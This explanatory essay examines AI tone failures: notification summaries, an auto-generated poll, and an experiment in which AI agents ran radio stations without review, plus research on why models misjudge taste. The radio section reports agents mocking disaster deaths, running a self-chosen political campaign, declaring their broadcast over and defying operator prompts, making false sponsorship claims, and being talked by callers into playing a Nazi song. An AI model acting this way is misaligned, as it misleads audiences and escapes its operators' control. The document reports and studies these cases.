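| Could I maybe collect my things on Sunday? | Makes a request that the other person can refuse | Will collect things on Sunday |

The apology and the thanks contain no name, place or task, so a model picking out key details will drop them first. It will also drop hedges such as "could I maybe", which turns the request into an announcement. Writing in clipped phrases also removes "I" and "you", so the summary, "Ending relationship; will collect things on Sunday", reads like a note about a delivery.

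The word limit only partly explains the problem. This summary has seven words, and a nine-word version, "Sorry; ending relationship; asks to collect things on Sunday", could have included both the apology and the request. An instruction to keep the sender's tone would therefore help a little, even within ten words. But the longer version is still cold, because an apology loses most of its force when somebody else reports it.

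Cutting the message off after ten words would be kinder. The phone would then show "I'm so sorry to do this today. I think we", which prepares the recipient for bad news and lets them choose when to read the rest. In *AI Summaries*, Mantia (2025) prefers this method for headlines, arguing that they already summarize articles and that shortening them again always removes something the publisher thought necessary. Cutting a message off preserves the sender's own words, and people often begin bad news gently. It works less well when the important part comes at the end, which is one reason to want a summary.

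### Idioms, crowds and stray details

A model can also produce a false and frightening summary by taking an idiomatic exaggeration literally. When one user's mother wrote "That hike almost killed me!", Apple's model turned it into "attempted suicide", according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. The sentence has only five words, so the length limit did not force the model to shorten it.

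TechSpot describes a similar case in which somebody wrote that a personal trainer had "killed" them, and the summary became "Trainer allegedly killed, need to go to the hospital." The model added "allegedly," a hedge typical of crime reporting, so it seems to have treated a complaint about a hard workout as news of a killing and used the matching register.

Combining several notifications can also create a false or tasteless impression. Disotto's doorbell camera sent separate alerts about people at the door, which Apple's software often added up to "5-7 people at your front door", a message that could suggest a home invasion. In 2025, heise's *AI summaries reactivated* quoted a summary of five news stories: "Cannabis smells everywhere; Ozzy Osbourne's influence on heavy metal; smell and age intelligence". Heise noted that every part was true but that together they made little sense. Separating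 stories only with semicolons gives them equal weight and no transition, so a summary in this style could easily place a fatal fire between a recipe and a football result.

According to heise, the underlying problem is that the model has too little information. It would need more details from the apps or the linked articles, but providing them would be technically hard to reconcile with Apple's emphasis on data protection. For a private message, the obvious addition is the rest of the conversation. If the hiker's family had been discussing her walk all morning, for example, a model given those messages would be much less likely to mistake her joke for a suicide attempt.

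A summary can also mislead through the details it keeps. AI Forensics' *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026) tested Apple's model on 200 generated news stories. The model's summaries mentioned the main character's ethnicity 53% of the time when that person was white, 64% when they were Black, and more than 80% when they were Hispanic or Asian. Each summary might be accurate and inoffensive, so nobody could detect this pattern by checking them one at a time. But someone who read many of them would get the impression that ethnicity matters more when a person is not white.

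AI Forensics also gave the model 900 ambiguous social situations, and in 15% of them it made a connection that was not in the text. Of these connections, 72% followed stereotypes. A Google model only a third as large invented connections in 6% of cases, so the small size of Apple's model does not by itself explain the fault. The test texts were artificial, so the results do not show how often real users receive such summaries.

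### Suspension, and a warning in red

News publishers objected mainly to false summaries. The best-known one, which Apple's software produced under the BBC's name, falsely claimed that the murder suspect Luigi Mangione had shot himself. heise's *Confusing AI summaries* reports that other summaries of BBC alerts invented a darts champion and wrongly announced that a tennis player had come out. MacRumors' *BBC Calls Out Apple's AI Feature for Creating More Fake News Headlines* (2025) reports that the BBC said Apple must fix the problem urgently because it had "happened multiple times". Apple at first mainly promised to make clearer which texts came from its software.

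Apple then suspended summaries for news and entertainment apps in its iOS 18.3 update. MacRumors' *iOS 18.3 Temporarily Removes Notification Summaries for News* (2025) reports that Apple also put the remaining summaries in italics, warned users in the settings that summaries could contain errors, and let them turn off summaries for an app from the lock screen. Summaries of personal messages continued, so users could still receive a break-up message as a ten-word summary.

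Apple brought back news summaries in a test version of iOS 26 in the summer of 2025. According to AppleInsider, only this category carried a red warning: "Summarization may change the meaning of the original headlines. Verify information". The feature reached all users of compatible phones that autumn, with a new footer, "Summarized by Apple Intelligence". In *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here’s what’s new*, a 9to5Mac reviewer who had previously noticed about one inaccurate summary a week could not recall any since the feature's return, and found no reports of new controversies.

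That is one person's impression of accuracy, and it may be out of date. iOS 27 brought a major overhaul of Apple's AI features in September 2026, according to *Apple Intelligence now requires almost double the iPhone storage on latest models* (Christoffel, 2026).

The warning is sensible advice about false headlines, but it does not help with a summary that is true and tactless. Opening the message would only have confirmed to the developer in New York that his girlfriend had left him.

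### When every word is accurate

One way to separate a factual error from a failure of tone is to correct the facts and see whether anything is still wrong.

| Item | After correcting the facts | Still inappropriate? |
|---|---|---|
| Obituary headline | "Brandon Hunter dead at 42" | No, though it is blunt |
| Summary of the hike | "Exhausted after hike" | No |
| Summary about Mangione | An accurate account of the BBC's report | No |
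| Microsoft's poll | No change, because it asserted nothing | Yes |
| Food bank in the travel list | The same entry, in a list with the right photographs | Yes |
| Summary of the break-up | No change, because it was true | Yes |

Better fact-checking would have prevented only the first three failures, so a company that measures just the accuracy of its summaries could see its results improve while the other failures continued.

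In the summer of 2026, after the death of the brother of Caroline Flack, a former presenter of the television show *Love Island*, people searched Google for news about him. *Google AI Overviews give 'incredibly worrying' prominence to suicide method* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that the AI summaries at the top of the results prominently displayed details of his suicide. The case belongs with the second group because the complaint concerned emphasis, but it was also a question of safety, since such details can endanger vulnerable readers.

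An editor who includes a distressing detail can keep it out of the headline and opening lines, but a short summary has no less prominent place to put it. If the software selects whatever answers the search most directly, a search about someone's death will also tend to bring up how they died. As with Microsoft's poll, the detail that best fits the task may be the one a considerate person would avoid.

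### The name that readers see

Readers of Microsoft's poll blamed the Guardian even though, according to The Verge, the poll was clearly labelled "Insights by AI". Bateson complained in a letter of "an almost complete absence of clear or transparent labelling" and objected that nothing showed users that the technology belonged to Microsoft. Both accounts can be true, because the label mentioned AI but no company, and a reader who saw it beside a Guardian article could reasonably assume that the Guardian had used AI.

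The other cases suggest that people generally blame whichever name they can see. Race Track wrote the article about Hunter, but a reader Tangermann quotes told MSN to pay its writers. TMZ, whose story Race Track had copied, apparently escaped criticism, presumably because its name did not appear. Apple's false summaries carried the BBC's name, and at first only a small icon with an arrow and lines of text showed that Apple was involved. This evidence comes from a few incidents and people upset enough to comment, so it does not show what share of readers blame the wrong organization.

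Misplaced blame weakens a platform's incentive to be careful. Microsoft chose to put polls beside other companies' articles and could gain from any extra participation, but some of the blame fell on a newspaper that had not seen the poll before its readers did. A label naming the responsible company would direct complaints to that company, but a bereaved family could still see the poll. Bateson's demand for approval in advance would do more, because it would give the decision to someone whose reputation was at risk.

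The Guardian could make that demand as a condition of licensing its articles to Microsoft. It had already asked Microsoft not to apply experimental AI to its journalism, but the poll appeared anyway. Publishers have less control over phone notifications. Apple's settings let phone owners decide whether to summarise news alerts, and Apple brought the feature back even though the BBC had asked it not to.

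## AI agents running radio stations without review

Microsoft's poll generator and KFC's notification software each did one part of a job, and people arranged the rest. An agent is an AI model that chooses and carries out a series of actions through software tools. It can do the whole job, from picking the material and writing the words to ordering the items and broadcasting them. Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI models by having them run small businesses, gave four agents a radio station each and published its account on 13 May 2026, after about six months of broadcasting.

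Anthropic's Claude ran a station called Thinking Frequencies, OpenAI's GPT ran OpenAIR, Google's Gemini ran Backlink Broadcast, and xAI's Grok ran Grok and Roll Radio. Each agent had $20 to buy music and the same brief instruction, which Gizmodo's *An Experiment Put LLMs in Charge of Radio Stations* quotes in part: "Develop your own radio personality and turn a profit". The instruction also told the agents that, as far as they knew, they would broadcast forever.

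### A loop with no editor

The agents controlled the music, the schedule and everything the presenters said, and they could search the web for news. Each agent worked in a loop, in which it picked a song, queued it, wrote commentary for a synthetic voice to read, and checked for messages. The song had to play and the commentary had to fill the gap, but no step checked whether the two belonged together.

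Checking whether each song suited the talk before it would have taken little work. A radio station only has to check the pairs it is about to broadcast, whereas a website has to allow for every possible pairing of story and advertisement. If the agent talks before every song and the songs last four minutes, there are at most 360 pairs a day, and the agent has both the talk and the song before either airs.

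Andon Labs deliberately ran the stations without review. Its co-founder Lukas Petersson, posting as lukaspetersson in *We let AIs run radio stations* on the forum Hacker News, wrote that the company lets AIs run businesses "without humans in the loop" and reports what can go wrong. Andon Labs used the stations to compare models, and an editor's corrections would have hidden the behaviour it wanted to observe. The stations are therefore a poor guide to what a broadcaster could achieve with the same models and some supervision.

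The budget made the talk between songs especially important. If $20 bought 20 four-minute songs, they would last 80 minutes played back to back, and the station would have played them all 72 times by the end of the fourth day. With no money left for more music, the agent would have to provide variety through what it said between songs.

### From a cyclone to "Timber"

Gemini 3 Pro, the first version of Gemini to run Backlink Broadcast, was inoffensive at first. Andon Labs thought it the best presenter of the four, with a warm and natural style. In *AI radio hosts demonstrate why AI can’t be trusted alone*, a report for The Verge, O'Brien called it a banal classic rock host and quoted its introduction to the Beatles' "Here Comes the Sun" as "a classic that needs no introduction".

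About 96 hours after the launch, Gemini was "already grasping for content", in Andon Labs' words. It started telling listeners about historical disasters and following each with a song that matched it ironically. In the best-known broadcast, it gave the date and place of the Bhola cyclone (12 November 1970, in East Pakistan, now Bangladesh), its wind speed (115 miles per hour) and the height of its storm surge (33 feet). "They estimate 500,000 people died," it continued, and then, without a transition, "It's going down, I'm yelling timber." It then announced the time, 3:33 PM, and played "Timber", a dance hit by Pitbull and Kesha.

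Andon Labs also recorded the model's reasoning, the text it wrote for itself before speaking. In a passage quoted in The Decoder's *Four AI models ran radio stations for six months*, Gemini wrote that the previous song was over and that it had the cyclone "locked and loaded", then explained the connection: "The theme is trees falling, it's literally 'it's going down'".

Gemini therefore chose "Timber" deliberately, because the song seemed to fit the cyclone story. An advertising system that places a luggage ad beside a murder story makes no such comparison. Gemini's choice took some understanding, because the lyrics share almost no vocabulary with an account of a cyclone and a word-matching program would have missed the song. Gemini had to connect a storm with falling trees, and falling trees with a logger's cry. The connection was also irrelevant, since most of the victims drowned in the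 storm surge.

It is harder to say whether Gemini expected the joke to offend. The passage opens with what looks like a title, "The Timber of Mortality", so the deaths were part of the theme, but the published extract doesn't mention how a listener might react. The reasoning shows that Gemini noticed the connection and used it, but not that it weighed the joke against the deaths and chose to make it anyway. A model's written reasoning may also leave out some of what influenced its choice.

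As in other juxtaposition failures, each half was acceptable alone. A short, factual account of the cyclone would suit a history programme, and "Timber" would suit a party. But Gemini spoke the lyric along with the death toll before the music began, so somebody could have stopped the segment by reading the script, without hearing the song.

Several reports got details of this broadcast wrong, and the errors change what it is evidence of. The Decoder attributes the broadcast to Gemini 3.1 Pro, a later model, and presents the reasoning as something the presenter said on air. According to Andon Labs, listeners never heard it. Explaining the pun aloud would have been a different and stranger mistake. Android Authority's *Gemini, Claude, and ChatGPT were asked to run a radio station* (2026) says that the station paired tragedies with songs for nearly three months. According to Andon Labs, the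 habit that lasted that long was a later one, the use of a set of corporate catchphrases.

Several people who replied to lukaspetersson about the broadcast found it the funniest thing they had read in a while. One defended it as gallows humour and asked why anybody would want to remove such charm, while another answered that most people would agree that jokes about the victims of a disaster aren't funny. The broadcast therefore looks like a disputed case under the test that nearly everyone in the audience must reject an item. However, these people were reading an anecdote about a machine, and were amused partly because the machine had got it so wrong. One described the reaction as a groan and a laugh "in an oh-no kind of way". Their replies are not evidence that they would have enjoyed the broadcast on a station they had turned on for music, let alone if they had family in Bangladesh.

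Gemini chose a song about falling because it fitted the disaster, whereas human programmers usually treat such a fit as a reason not to play a song. The same commenter who objected to the joke recalled "Perfekte Welle" ("Perfect Wave"), a German hit of 2004 that most radio stations dropped after the Indian Ocean tsunami that December. The stations saw that a song about a wave would be too painful to hear after the tsunami, even if no announcer mentioned the death toll.

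### One killing on four stations

Gemini chose the Bhola cyclone as a subject itself, but in January 2026 all four stations had the same news story to cover. Agents of ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis, and federal agents and protesters then clashed in the city. The stations had access to the same web, but each handled the story differently.

Claude's station, then run by Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, became angrier week by week. The model named Good, condemned the White House and, The Decoder reports, spent the rest of its money on protest songs. O'Brien lists Marvin Gaye's "What's Going On", Bob Marley's "Get Up, Stand Up" and Pete Seeger's "Solidarity Forever". On 23 January the model spoke directly to ICE agents. *4 AI Models Ran Their Own Radio Stations* (Ducrocq, 2026) probably quotes this address, including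 the line "You still have TIME to refuse orders." Ducrocq took it to be aimed at listeners, but the mention of orders suggests it was meant for the agents.

One of Claude's introductions, like Gemini's, went straight from violence to a cheerful pop hit and named a theme that joined them. Claude told listeners that tear gas was filling the streets of Minneapolis, said that the next song was "about refusing to be silent", and played Katy Perry's "Roar". But Claude took its theme from what the protesters thought they were doing, while Gemini took its theme from a pun that had nothing to do with the people who died. A protester might have found "Roar" a little glib, but could hardly have thought that the station was mocking the protests.

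Claude's speech had the seriousness that Gemini's lacked, but took it too far. People who tuned in for music got a campaign that the agent had decided on by itself. Andon Labs thought the choice of event was "probably arbitrary" and that other news would have led Claude to take up another cause in the same way. Opinions about the result depend heavily on politics. Some Hacker News commenters cheered Claude on, while a listener who supported the immigration agency would presumably have switched off.

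GPT's station hardly reacted to the shooting. According to Gizmodo, it discussed the event in several broadcasts but gave no details and never named Good. Most of its output was slow, literary prose, such as an imaginary postcard to "the office stairwell window", along with careful notes on producers and release years. Andon Labs counted each station's mentions of real political people and organisations. GPT's station averaged 1.3 a day and never exceeded 11, while each of the other stations passed 100 on several days.

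Andon Labs considered this exemplary, writing that GPT showed what AI radio looks like "when nothing goes wrong". GPT avoided giving offence, but a sanitised account can also fail, as the BBC's guidance on war recognises. GPT returned to the shooting several times without saying who died or how, which conveyed a mood without telling listeners what had happened. A music station could properly have said nothing about the killing, or given the facts in two sentences. Either would be easier to defend than GPT's vague references, though these are unlikely to have hurt anyone.

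The other two stations barely engaged with the event. Andon Labs found ghost stories on Grok's station and jargon on Gemini's. Grok had a more basic problem: it did not reliably separate its working notes from its script. Mathematical formatting turned up in the broadcasts, and one item consisted of the single word "post". At another time, the station announced "weather is fifty six degrees with clear skies" about every three minutes for 84 days, or some 40,000 times, though the weather presumably changed over that period. A station whose output does not respond to outside events can get the tone of a killing right only by luck.

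### The same format for every story

Andon Labs later replaced Gemini 3 Pro with newer versions of Gemini, which ended their links with "Stay in the manifest" and addressed the audience as "biological processors". Use of the first phrase rose from 80 times a day to 229, or about once every six minutes. The Decoder reports that it appeared in 99% of broadcasts for 84 days in a row. Every segment followed the same pattern, with eight programme names that changed with the time of day. Andon Labs called the result "unbearable to listen to".

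This was effectively a template, and it had grown out of Gemini's repetition. Unlike the templates behind KFC's notification and Facebook's balloons, it had no designer, so nobody had approved the fixed wording or thought about what might go into the gap.

An AI-run station used the same format for 99% of its broadcasts, including its report of the strike that killed Iran's leader. Listeners heard about a killing that might start a wider war in the same wording that introduced the afternoon's music. A human newsreader drops the usual jingles and slogans for such news. When every item has the same slogan, listeners cannot tell from the presentation that anything serious has happened.

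Within a few months of making a pun about half a million deaths, Gemini also made the opposite mistake and described a trivial problem as a catastrophe. When the station ran out of money and could not buy songs, it told listeners, "We are currently experiencing an absolute digital blockade", and said the market had "violently rejected" its purchases. Two payments had indeed failed, but the wording made this sound like an act of war. O'Brien compared the performance to the conspiracy broadcaster Alex Jones.

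### An agent that asked to stop

Unlike the models on the other stations, Claude came to describe its own continuous broadcast as inhumane, after becoming interested in trade unions and working hours. On 4 March it told listeners that the system was "designed to keep me performing" and referred them to real organisations that help immigrants. Ducrocq quotes a sign-off in which it declared "This broadcast is over" after saying that the show had no audience that needed it.

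Andon Labs had set up automatic messages of encouragement to keep the station going. Claude treated them as orders from an authority and grew more defiant. The messages were also a small failure of tone, since they cheerfully encouraged Claude just after it had given reasons for stopping, and their fixed text could not address those reasons.

Whatever the merits of its complaint, the model was right that the stations had been broadcasting to almost nobody. A presenter with nothing to say and no listeners might sensibly play music and keep quiet, but the loop repeatedly prompted for commentary, much as KFC's software required an offer for every observance. Gemini responded with disasters and then slogans, and Claude with a cause and then a resignation. The explanation of why capable models produce bad taste covers how such habits reinforce themselves.

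### When listeners arrived

Andon Labs opened the stations to the public in mid-May and added a telephone line. Shimabukuro (2026), in an article written with ChatGPT's help, reports the results the company published on 7 July. The shares and hourly income in the table are calculated from those figures.

| Station | Hours of listening since the launch | Share of all listening | Income | Income per hour of listening |
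|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 11,200 | 41% | $2,662 | $0.24 |
| Gemini | 9,700 | 35% | $1,948 | $0.20 |
| GPT | 4,300 | 16% | $586 | $0.14 |
| Grok | 2,400 | 9% | $505 | $0.21 |

The listening times in the table are a poor measure of how much people liked the presenters, because most of the audience had heard of the stations through reports of their misbehaviour. In the week of the launch, Grok's station got stuck and announced Miles Davis's "All Blues" over and over in different voices. A Hacker News commenter noted that about ten people had tuned in and that the average session lasted more than five minutes. They were staying to hear it fail. The station that Andon Labs had singled out as the one where nothing went wrong came third, and earned less per hour of listening than Grok's.

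Claude's lead may be better explained by the model its station was using by then, Claude Opus 4.7, a larger and more stable model that had taken over in April. It often greeted particular listeners and spoke warmly to them, while GPT engaged with them less. Shimabukuro points out that the same warmth could become a problem if a presenter kept up a relationship with one listener for weeks.

Contact with the public also led to new kinds of failure. Callers and correspondents could give the agents instructions, and some did so for fun. They persuaded Gemini to change languages and, on one occasion, to play a Nazi marching song, for which it then apologised. The apology suggests that the model could recognise the song as unacceptable, but only after it had aired.

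Grok took one dollar from somebody and then promoted the payer as a major sponsor 131 times, for less than a cent a mention. Gemini had earlier charged a start-up $45 for a month of advertising. Grok had also falsely boasted of sponsorship by crypto companies and xAI. The mentions of the real payer were based on an actual payment, but their number and tone were out of proportion to it. The station later deteriorated so far that Andon Labs paused it.

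### What one run of each model can show

The experiment shows that such failures can happen with a capable model, ordinary tools and an ordinary commercial instruction. Gemini deliberately paired an account of half a million deaths with a dance song. A short trial can miss the problem, since anyone who tested Gemini for only its first three days would have heard an agreeable presenter and no such pairings.

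Comparisons between the models are much weaker, because Andon Labs ran each station only once. Suppose that all four models were equally likely to start pairing disasters with pop songs, and that each had a one in four chance of doing so. The chance that exactly one of the four stations would do it is then

4 × 0.25 × 0.75³ ≈ 0.42.

If the models were identical, about two experiments in five would still produce a result that looks like a peculiarity of one of them. The figure of one in four is invented, but nobody knows the real one or could determine it from a single run. A Hacker News commenter rightly asked whether two separate Claudes would have developed similar personalities.

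Andon Labs also changed the models while the stations were on the air.

| Station | Earlier model and what it did | Later model and what it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Haiku 4.5: outrage, protest songs, attempts to stop | Opus 4.7: more stable, warm towards listeners |
| Gemini | 3 Pro: disasters with ironic songs | Flash and 3.1 Pro: catchphrases and a fixed format |
| Grok | Earlier versions: stray notes, repeated weather reports | 4.3: speech in only about 3% of 5,404 messages |

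Many reports, including those by Gizmodo and Ducrocq, name only the models that were running in May, so a reader could easily blame Claude Opus 4.7 for Haiku 4.5's protests. The table does not show what caused each change. Each new model took over its predecessor's history, so its behaviour might reflect its own tendencies, the inherited history, or both. To separate them, Andon Labs would have had to start some copies of the new model with the old history and others with none.

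Andon Labs did not compare the agents with human presenters, and it isn't obvious what a fair comparison would be. Human presenters also make terrible transitions, but they work for only a few hours at a time and have colleagues who react to their mistakes. One commenter suggested that the agents had behaved much like people in solitary confinement, made to present around the clock with nothing but a news feed. In *Four AI radio stations demonstrate potential and peril*, a piece for the radio trade publication RAIN News, Hill judged them more leniently and found the result impressive for "newbie bot-DJs with little training". That could well be right about most of the output. Andon Labs did not ask listeners to rate a sample of the broadcasts, so nobody knows what proportion an ordinary audience would have found tasteless, and the striking examples are not enough to estimate it.

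### Other automated broadcasters in 2026

Most stations that use AI presenters have kept more control than Andon Labs did. Radio Tel Aviv gives a two-hour weekday programme to Odelia AI, whose makers call it Israel's first autonomous radio host, though the process Shimabukuro describes sounds less autonomous. Gemini drafts the script, and a person reviews and edits it before other software turns it into speech. Odelia had not missed a show in six months. Her makers' account omits the number of unsuitable lines the editor removed, which would be more useful here.

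HIPTHER.FM, which began on 28 July, serves people who work in gaming, financial technology and similar industries. Software collects headlines from news feeds, rewrites them as scripts and reads out a bulletin every hour from seven in the morning until seven in the evening, with two synthetic hosts and AI-composed music between bulletins. The narrow subject keeps out most wars and disasters, but it won't keep out all distressing news, such as an executive's death or customers' financial ruin, and a lively host will introduce whatever comes next.

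Other stations hand more of the work to AI. dev.ua's *AI models were given control of radio stations* mentions WRIT-FM, a 24-hour station started by the economist Khaled Eltohi, where Claude produces all the content in real time. Claw-fm, launched in February, plays music made by AI agents around the clock. Neither seems to have produced anything like the "Timber" broadcast, but few people have reported on them, and Andon Labs is unusual in publishing its worst moments and the reasoning behind them.

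Regulators have so far focused on disclosure. Since 1 July 2026, Australian commercial stations have had to tell listeners when a synthetic voice hosts a regular programme or a news broadcast. Such a notice would not have prevented the pairing of "Timber" with the cyclone. The European Union's transparency rules, which began to apply on 2 August, address the lack of review more directly. They require disclosure for some AI-generated content on matters of public interest if it has not been under human editorial control, which gives broadcasters that want to avoid the label a reason to hire an editor.

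## Why models that can recognise bad taste still produce it

Gemini played the Nazi marching song and then apologised for it. Researchers have found similar gaps between what language models can recognise and what they do, mostly in tests of grammar, arithmetic and coding. Their findings support several rival explanations, and a remedy that would work if one explanation is correct may be useless if another is.

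### Five explanations and a missing fact

| Explanation | What it predicts | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the social knowledge | It approves the item even when someone asks, in a new conversation, whether the item is suitable | A more capable model |
| It has the knowledge, but nothing prompts it to check | It rejects the item when asked, and writes better after a short reminder | A reminder or a separate check |
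| Its goal rewards wit, profit or attention | Failures become more common under such a goal, even in a short run | A different goal |
| Training gave it an upbeat default tone | It is too cheerful on many different tasks, from the first message | Different training, or clear instructions about tone |
| Its own earlier output pulls it into a fixed style | Early items are fine, later ones are worse, and clearing the history helps | A shorter history |

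More than one of these explanations may apply to the same incident. For example, a profit goal could lead a model to try a joke about a disaster, and its own history could then lead it to repeat the joke every day.

A model can also produce something tasteless because it lacks information about its audience. A model that suggests a romantic weekend to a man whose wife has just left him may have good taste but not know about the separation. A second model with the same information would approve the suggestion too, so an extra check would not help. Telling the model about the separation should prevent the mistake, while a general reminder to be tactful should do little.

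### Judging and writing on the same items

To find out whether a model's good judgment carries over into its writing, researchers have to test both on the same material. Sieker and Zarrieß (2026) did this in *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* with 14 models and three tasks, two in German and one in English.

| Task | What the model wrote | What the model judged |
|---|---|---|
| False presuppositions | An answer to a prompt that takes something false for granted | Whether an answer accepted or rejected the false assumption |
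| Word choice | One of two words, such as "the" or "a", to fill a gap in a story | Whether a completed sentence was appropriate |
| Deduction | A colour that makes a conclusion follow from some statements | Whether a completed conclusion followed |

Their example of a false presupposition is the question "How old is the current king of France?", to which a good answer is that France has no king. In the word choice task, "a sun" would be wrong when "the sun" is an option, because "a" suggests there are several. Both tasks belong to pragmatics, since the fault lies in what the words take for granted or suggest.

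Ten of the 14 models were more accurate at judging word choice than at choosing words. The table shows six models whose answers were mostly in a usable format.

| Model | Correct judgments | Correct choices when writing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 100% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 96% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 67% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 86% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82% | 100% |

The two newest models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, showed the opposite pattern, always choosing the right word but sometimes misjudging a finished sentence.

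Sieker and Zarrieß also tested whether a model was more likely to write correctly on items it had judged correctly, and the answer varied by task. In one set of false presuppositions, GPT-4o wrote a good answer for 61% of the items it judged correctly and 5% of those it misjudged. But in the word choice task, it chose the right word for 64% of the items it judged correctly and all of those it misjudged.

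A few items that are easy to write but hard to judge are enough to produce this odd result, so it need not mean that good judgment gets in the way of writing. Most of the models tended to write "a" whether or not it was right, so they did well on items that called for "a". Some of them also wrongly accepted "the" in those items.

Sieker and Zarrieß found the clearest gap between recognising and producing the right word when the models preferred a different word by default. The models often wrote "a" where they needed "the", but recognised the mistake in a finished sentence. This is a small-scale version of the default tone explanation, except that the default is a word rather than a cheerful tone. The models may prefer "a" partly because they copy it from the preceding sentence in these stories.

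The other two tasks are weaker evidence that models judge better than they write. Only three models were tested on the false presupposition task. When judging, they were shown the false assumption explicitly, but they had to notice it themselves when writing. In one set, Mistral 7B wrote a good answer 2% of the time and judged correctly 33% of the time, but random guessing among the three available labels would also have scored 33%.

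Guessing also affects scores on the deduction task. Llama 3.1 8B named a suitable colour only 3% of the time but judged conclusions correctly 51% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Formatting problems affected scores too. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 5% on judgment, but the researchers' software could read only 5% of its judgments, so nearly all the readable ones were correct. Qwen 3 14B appeared to judge far better than it wrote, but the software could read none of its written answers.

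Word choice is the fairest comparison, because the models had two options both as writers and as judges. It shows that a good score for judging does not guarantee good writing, so developers need to test the two separately. It does not show that frontier models in general judge better than they write, since the two newest models did the opposite and companies have since released several newer generations. No task concerned grief, humour or taste, so a model that always picks the right article could still write a bad condolence card. Each task also used only one wording of the instructions to the judge.

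### An older paradox in the opposite direction

Earlier researchers worried about models that could write better than they could judge. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) proposed that models learn to generate more readily than they learn to understand, whereas people usually find generating harder. It suggested two kinds of test: in one, a model selects the right answer from a list, for a task it can also do by writing; in the other, it answers questions about the content and appropriateness of something it has written.

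A follow-up, *The Generative AI Paradox on Evaluation* (2024), gave an example in which GPT-4 answered a question correctly and then marked the same answer wrong. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved similarly on word choice, while most of the older and smaller models did the opposite. Whether a model is better at producing or judging therefore depends on the model and the task.

A model's judgments can be inconsistent with its own output even when it both writes and judges better than its rivals. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (2025) separates consistency within a model from comparisons between models, and cites evidence that more capable models tend to be better judges. A broadcaster could therefore reasonably choose the model with better judgment, but could not assume that it would apply that judgment to its own scripts.

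### Knowledge that nothing calls up

Some of the best evidence that models fail to use what they know comes from arithmetic. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed the same error in either the user's message or the model's reply. In one version, the user asked for the sum of 1 and 1 and suggested the answer 3. In the other, the user only asked the question, and the 3 appeared as the model's own reply. Everything else was the same, so a model that corrected the user's error but not its own must have known the right answer.

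Tsui measured the difference as

blind spot = 1 − (share of its own errors corrected) / (share of the user's errors corrected).

A model that corrects 80% of the user's errors and 28% of its own, for instance, has a blind spot of 65%. The average was 64.5% across 14 open models with no special training in step-by-step reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4, a more advanced commercial model, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

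Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. Tsui traces the problem to training examples. In five common collections, the typical example contained no words that signal a correction, such as "wait" or "however". In two collections written by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Training a model on 5,306 examples of error correction reduced its blind spot by 76%.

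The effect was much smaller for mistakes that the models had made themselves. When Tsui showed them their own uncorrected errors as if a user had made them, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Planted errors are often obvious, whereas a model's own uncorrected errors are by definition ones it has already missed. Tastelessness is also less clear-cut than an arithmetic error. A model that writes "Wait" after a bad joke about a cyclone might withdraw the joke, or it might just try to make it funnier.

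Models can also identify what a person believes but fail to predict what that person will do. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, tested three open models on short stories. For example, a shopper might pick up a sealed carton of milk that has gone sour, and the model might be asked whether the shopper knows about the milk, or whether the shopper will pay for it or complain. On such questions, Llama 3.1 8B correctly identified what the character knew or believed 99.4% of the time but correctly predicted the character's behaviour only 28.9% of the time. Guessing between the two options would have scored 50%.

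Reminding the model of the character's state of mind raised its accuracy in predicting behaviour to 63.2%, which supports the idea that unused knowledge explains part of the gap. But Saxena and colleagues warn that such an improvement doesn't prove the model already had everything it needed, and the reminder supplies part of the reasoning. A prompt that improves one social skill can also damage another. Worked examples raised the score for predicting behaviour to 66% but lowered the score for judging whether behaviour was reasonable from 26.2% to 14%.

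### Rewards for winning an audience

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested what happens when a model is trained to win over an audience. Two small open models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts about news stories. Another model played 20 audience members with different personalities, who chose between two versions of each text. El and Zou trained both models on the versions that most of the audience preferred, then used GPT-4o to look for false or harmful content.

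After training with the more elaborate of two methods, Qwen's posts won 57.5% of contests against the untrained model's, but the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. In one case, training led a model to inflate the number of deaths reported in a news article. Across both models and all five kinds of harm measured, nine of ten comparisons showed an increase, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful.

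The exception was disinformation in Llama's posts, which fell from 7.8% to 5.5% even though the posts became slightly more popular. Rewarding a model for attention therefore does not always make it worse. The result depends on what the audience likes, and an audience that disliked jokes about the dead would teach a model to avoid them.

This is only indirect evidence about tone. El and Zou measured falsehood and harm, which can occur in a solemn text. They also changed the models through training, whereas Andon Labs only told its agents to make a profit. An instruction might have a weaker effect than training, or one that varies more from model to model.

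### A cheerful default

Developers usually train a chatbot on people's preferences between possible replies. They often use a second model, called a preference model, to predict which reply people would choose. Any quirk in those predictions can carry over into the chatbot's replies. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that preference models favoured replies with lists and other visible structure 89.5% of the time and wordier replies 60.1% of the time, and misjudged the value of vagueness and jargon in more than half of cases. An excessive liking for cheerful replies could enter a chatbot in the same way, though cheerfulness is not one of these features.

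*Incongruent Positivity* (Almajed and ALdayel, 2025) studied misplaced cheerfulness in replies to Reddit posts. It compared a person's reply with a language model's for each of 379 posts about grief or anxiety and 366 about milder troubles, such as relationship problems. Annotators marked replies that dismissed the problem, played it down or offered unrealistic hope. In one paraphrased example, a student describes being burned out, and the reply is that everyone goes through this and that drinking more water might help.

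The model's replies had these faults more often than people's, especially on the serious subjects. But the comparison favoured people, because the study used the highest-ranked human reply to each post and did not select the model's best reply from several attempts. The model, Llama 3.2 1B, was tiny even when the study appeared. The results are a poor guide to how a current frontier model would answer a grieving person.

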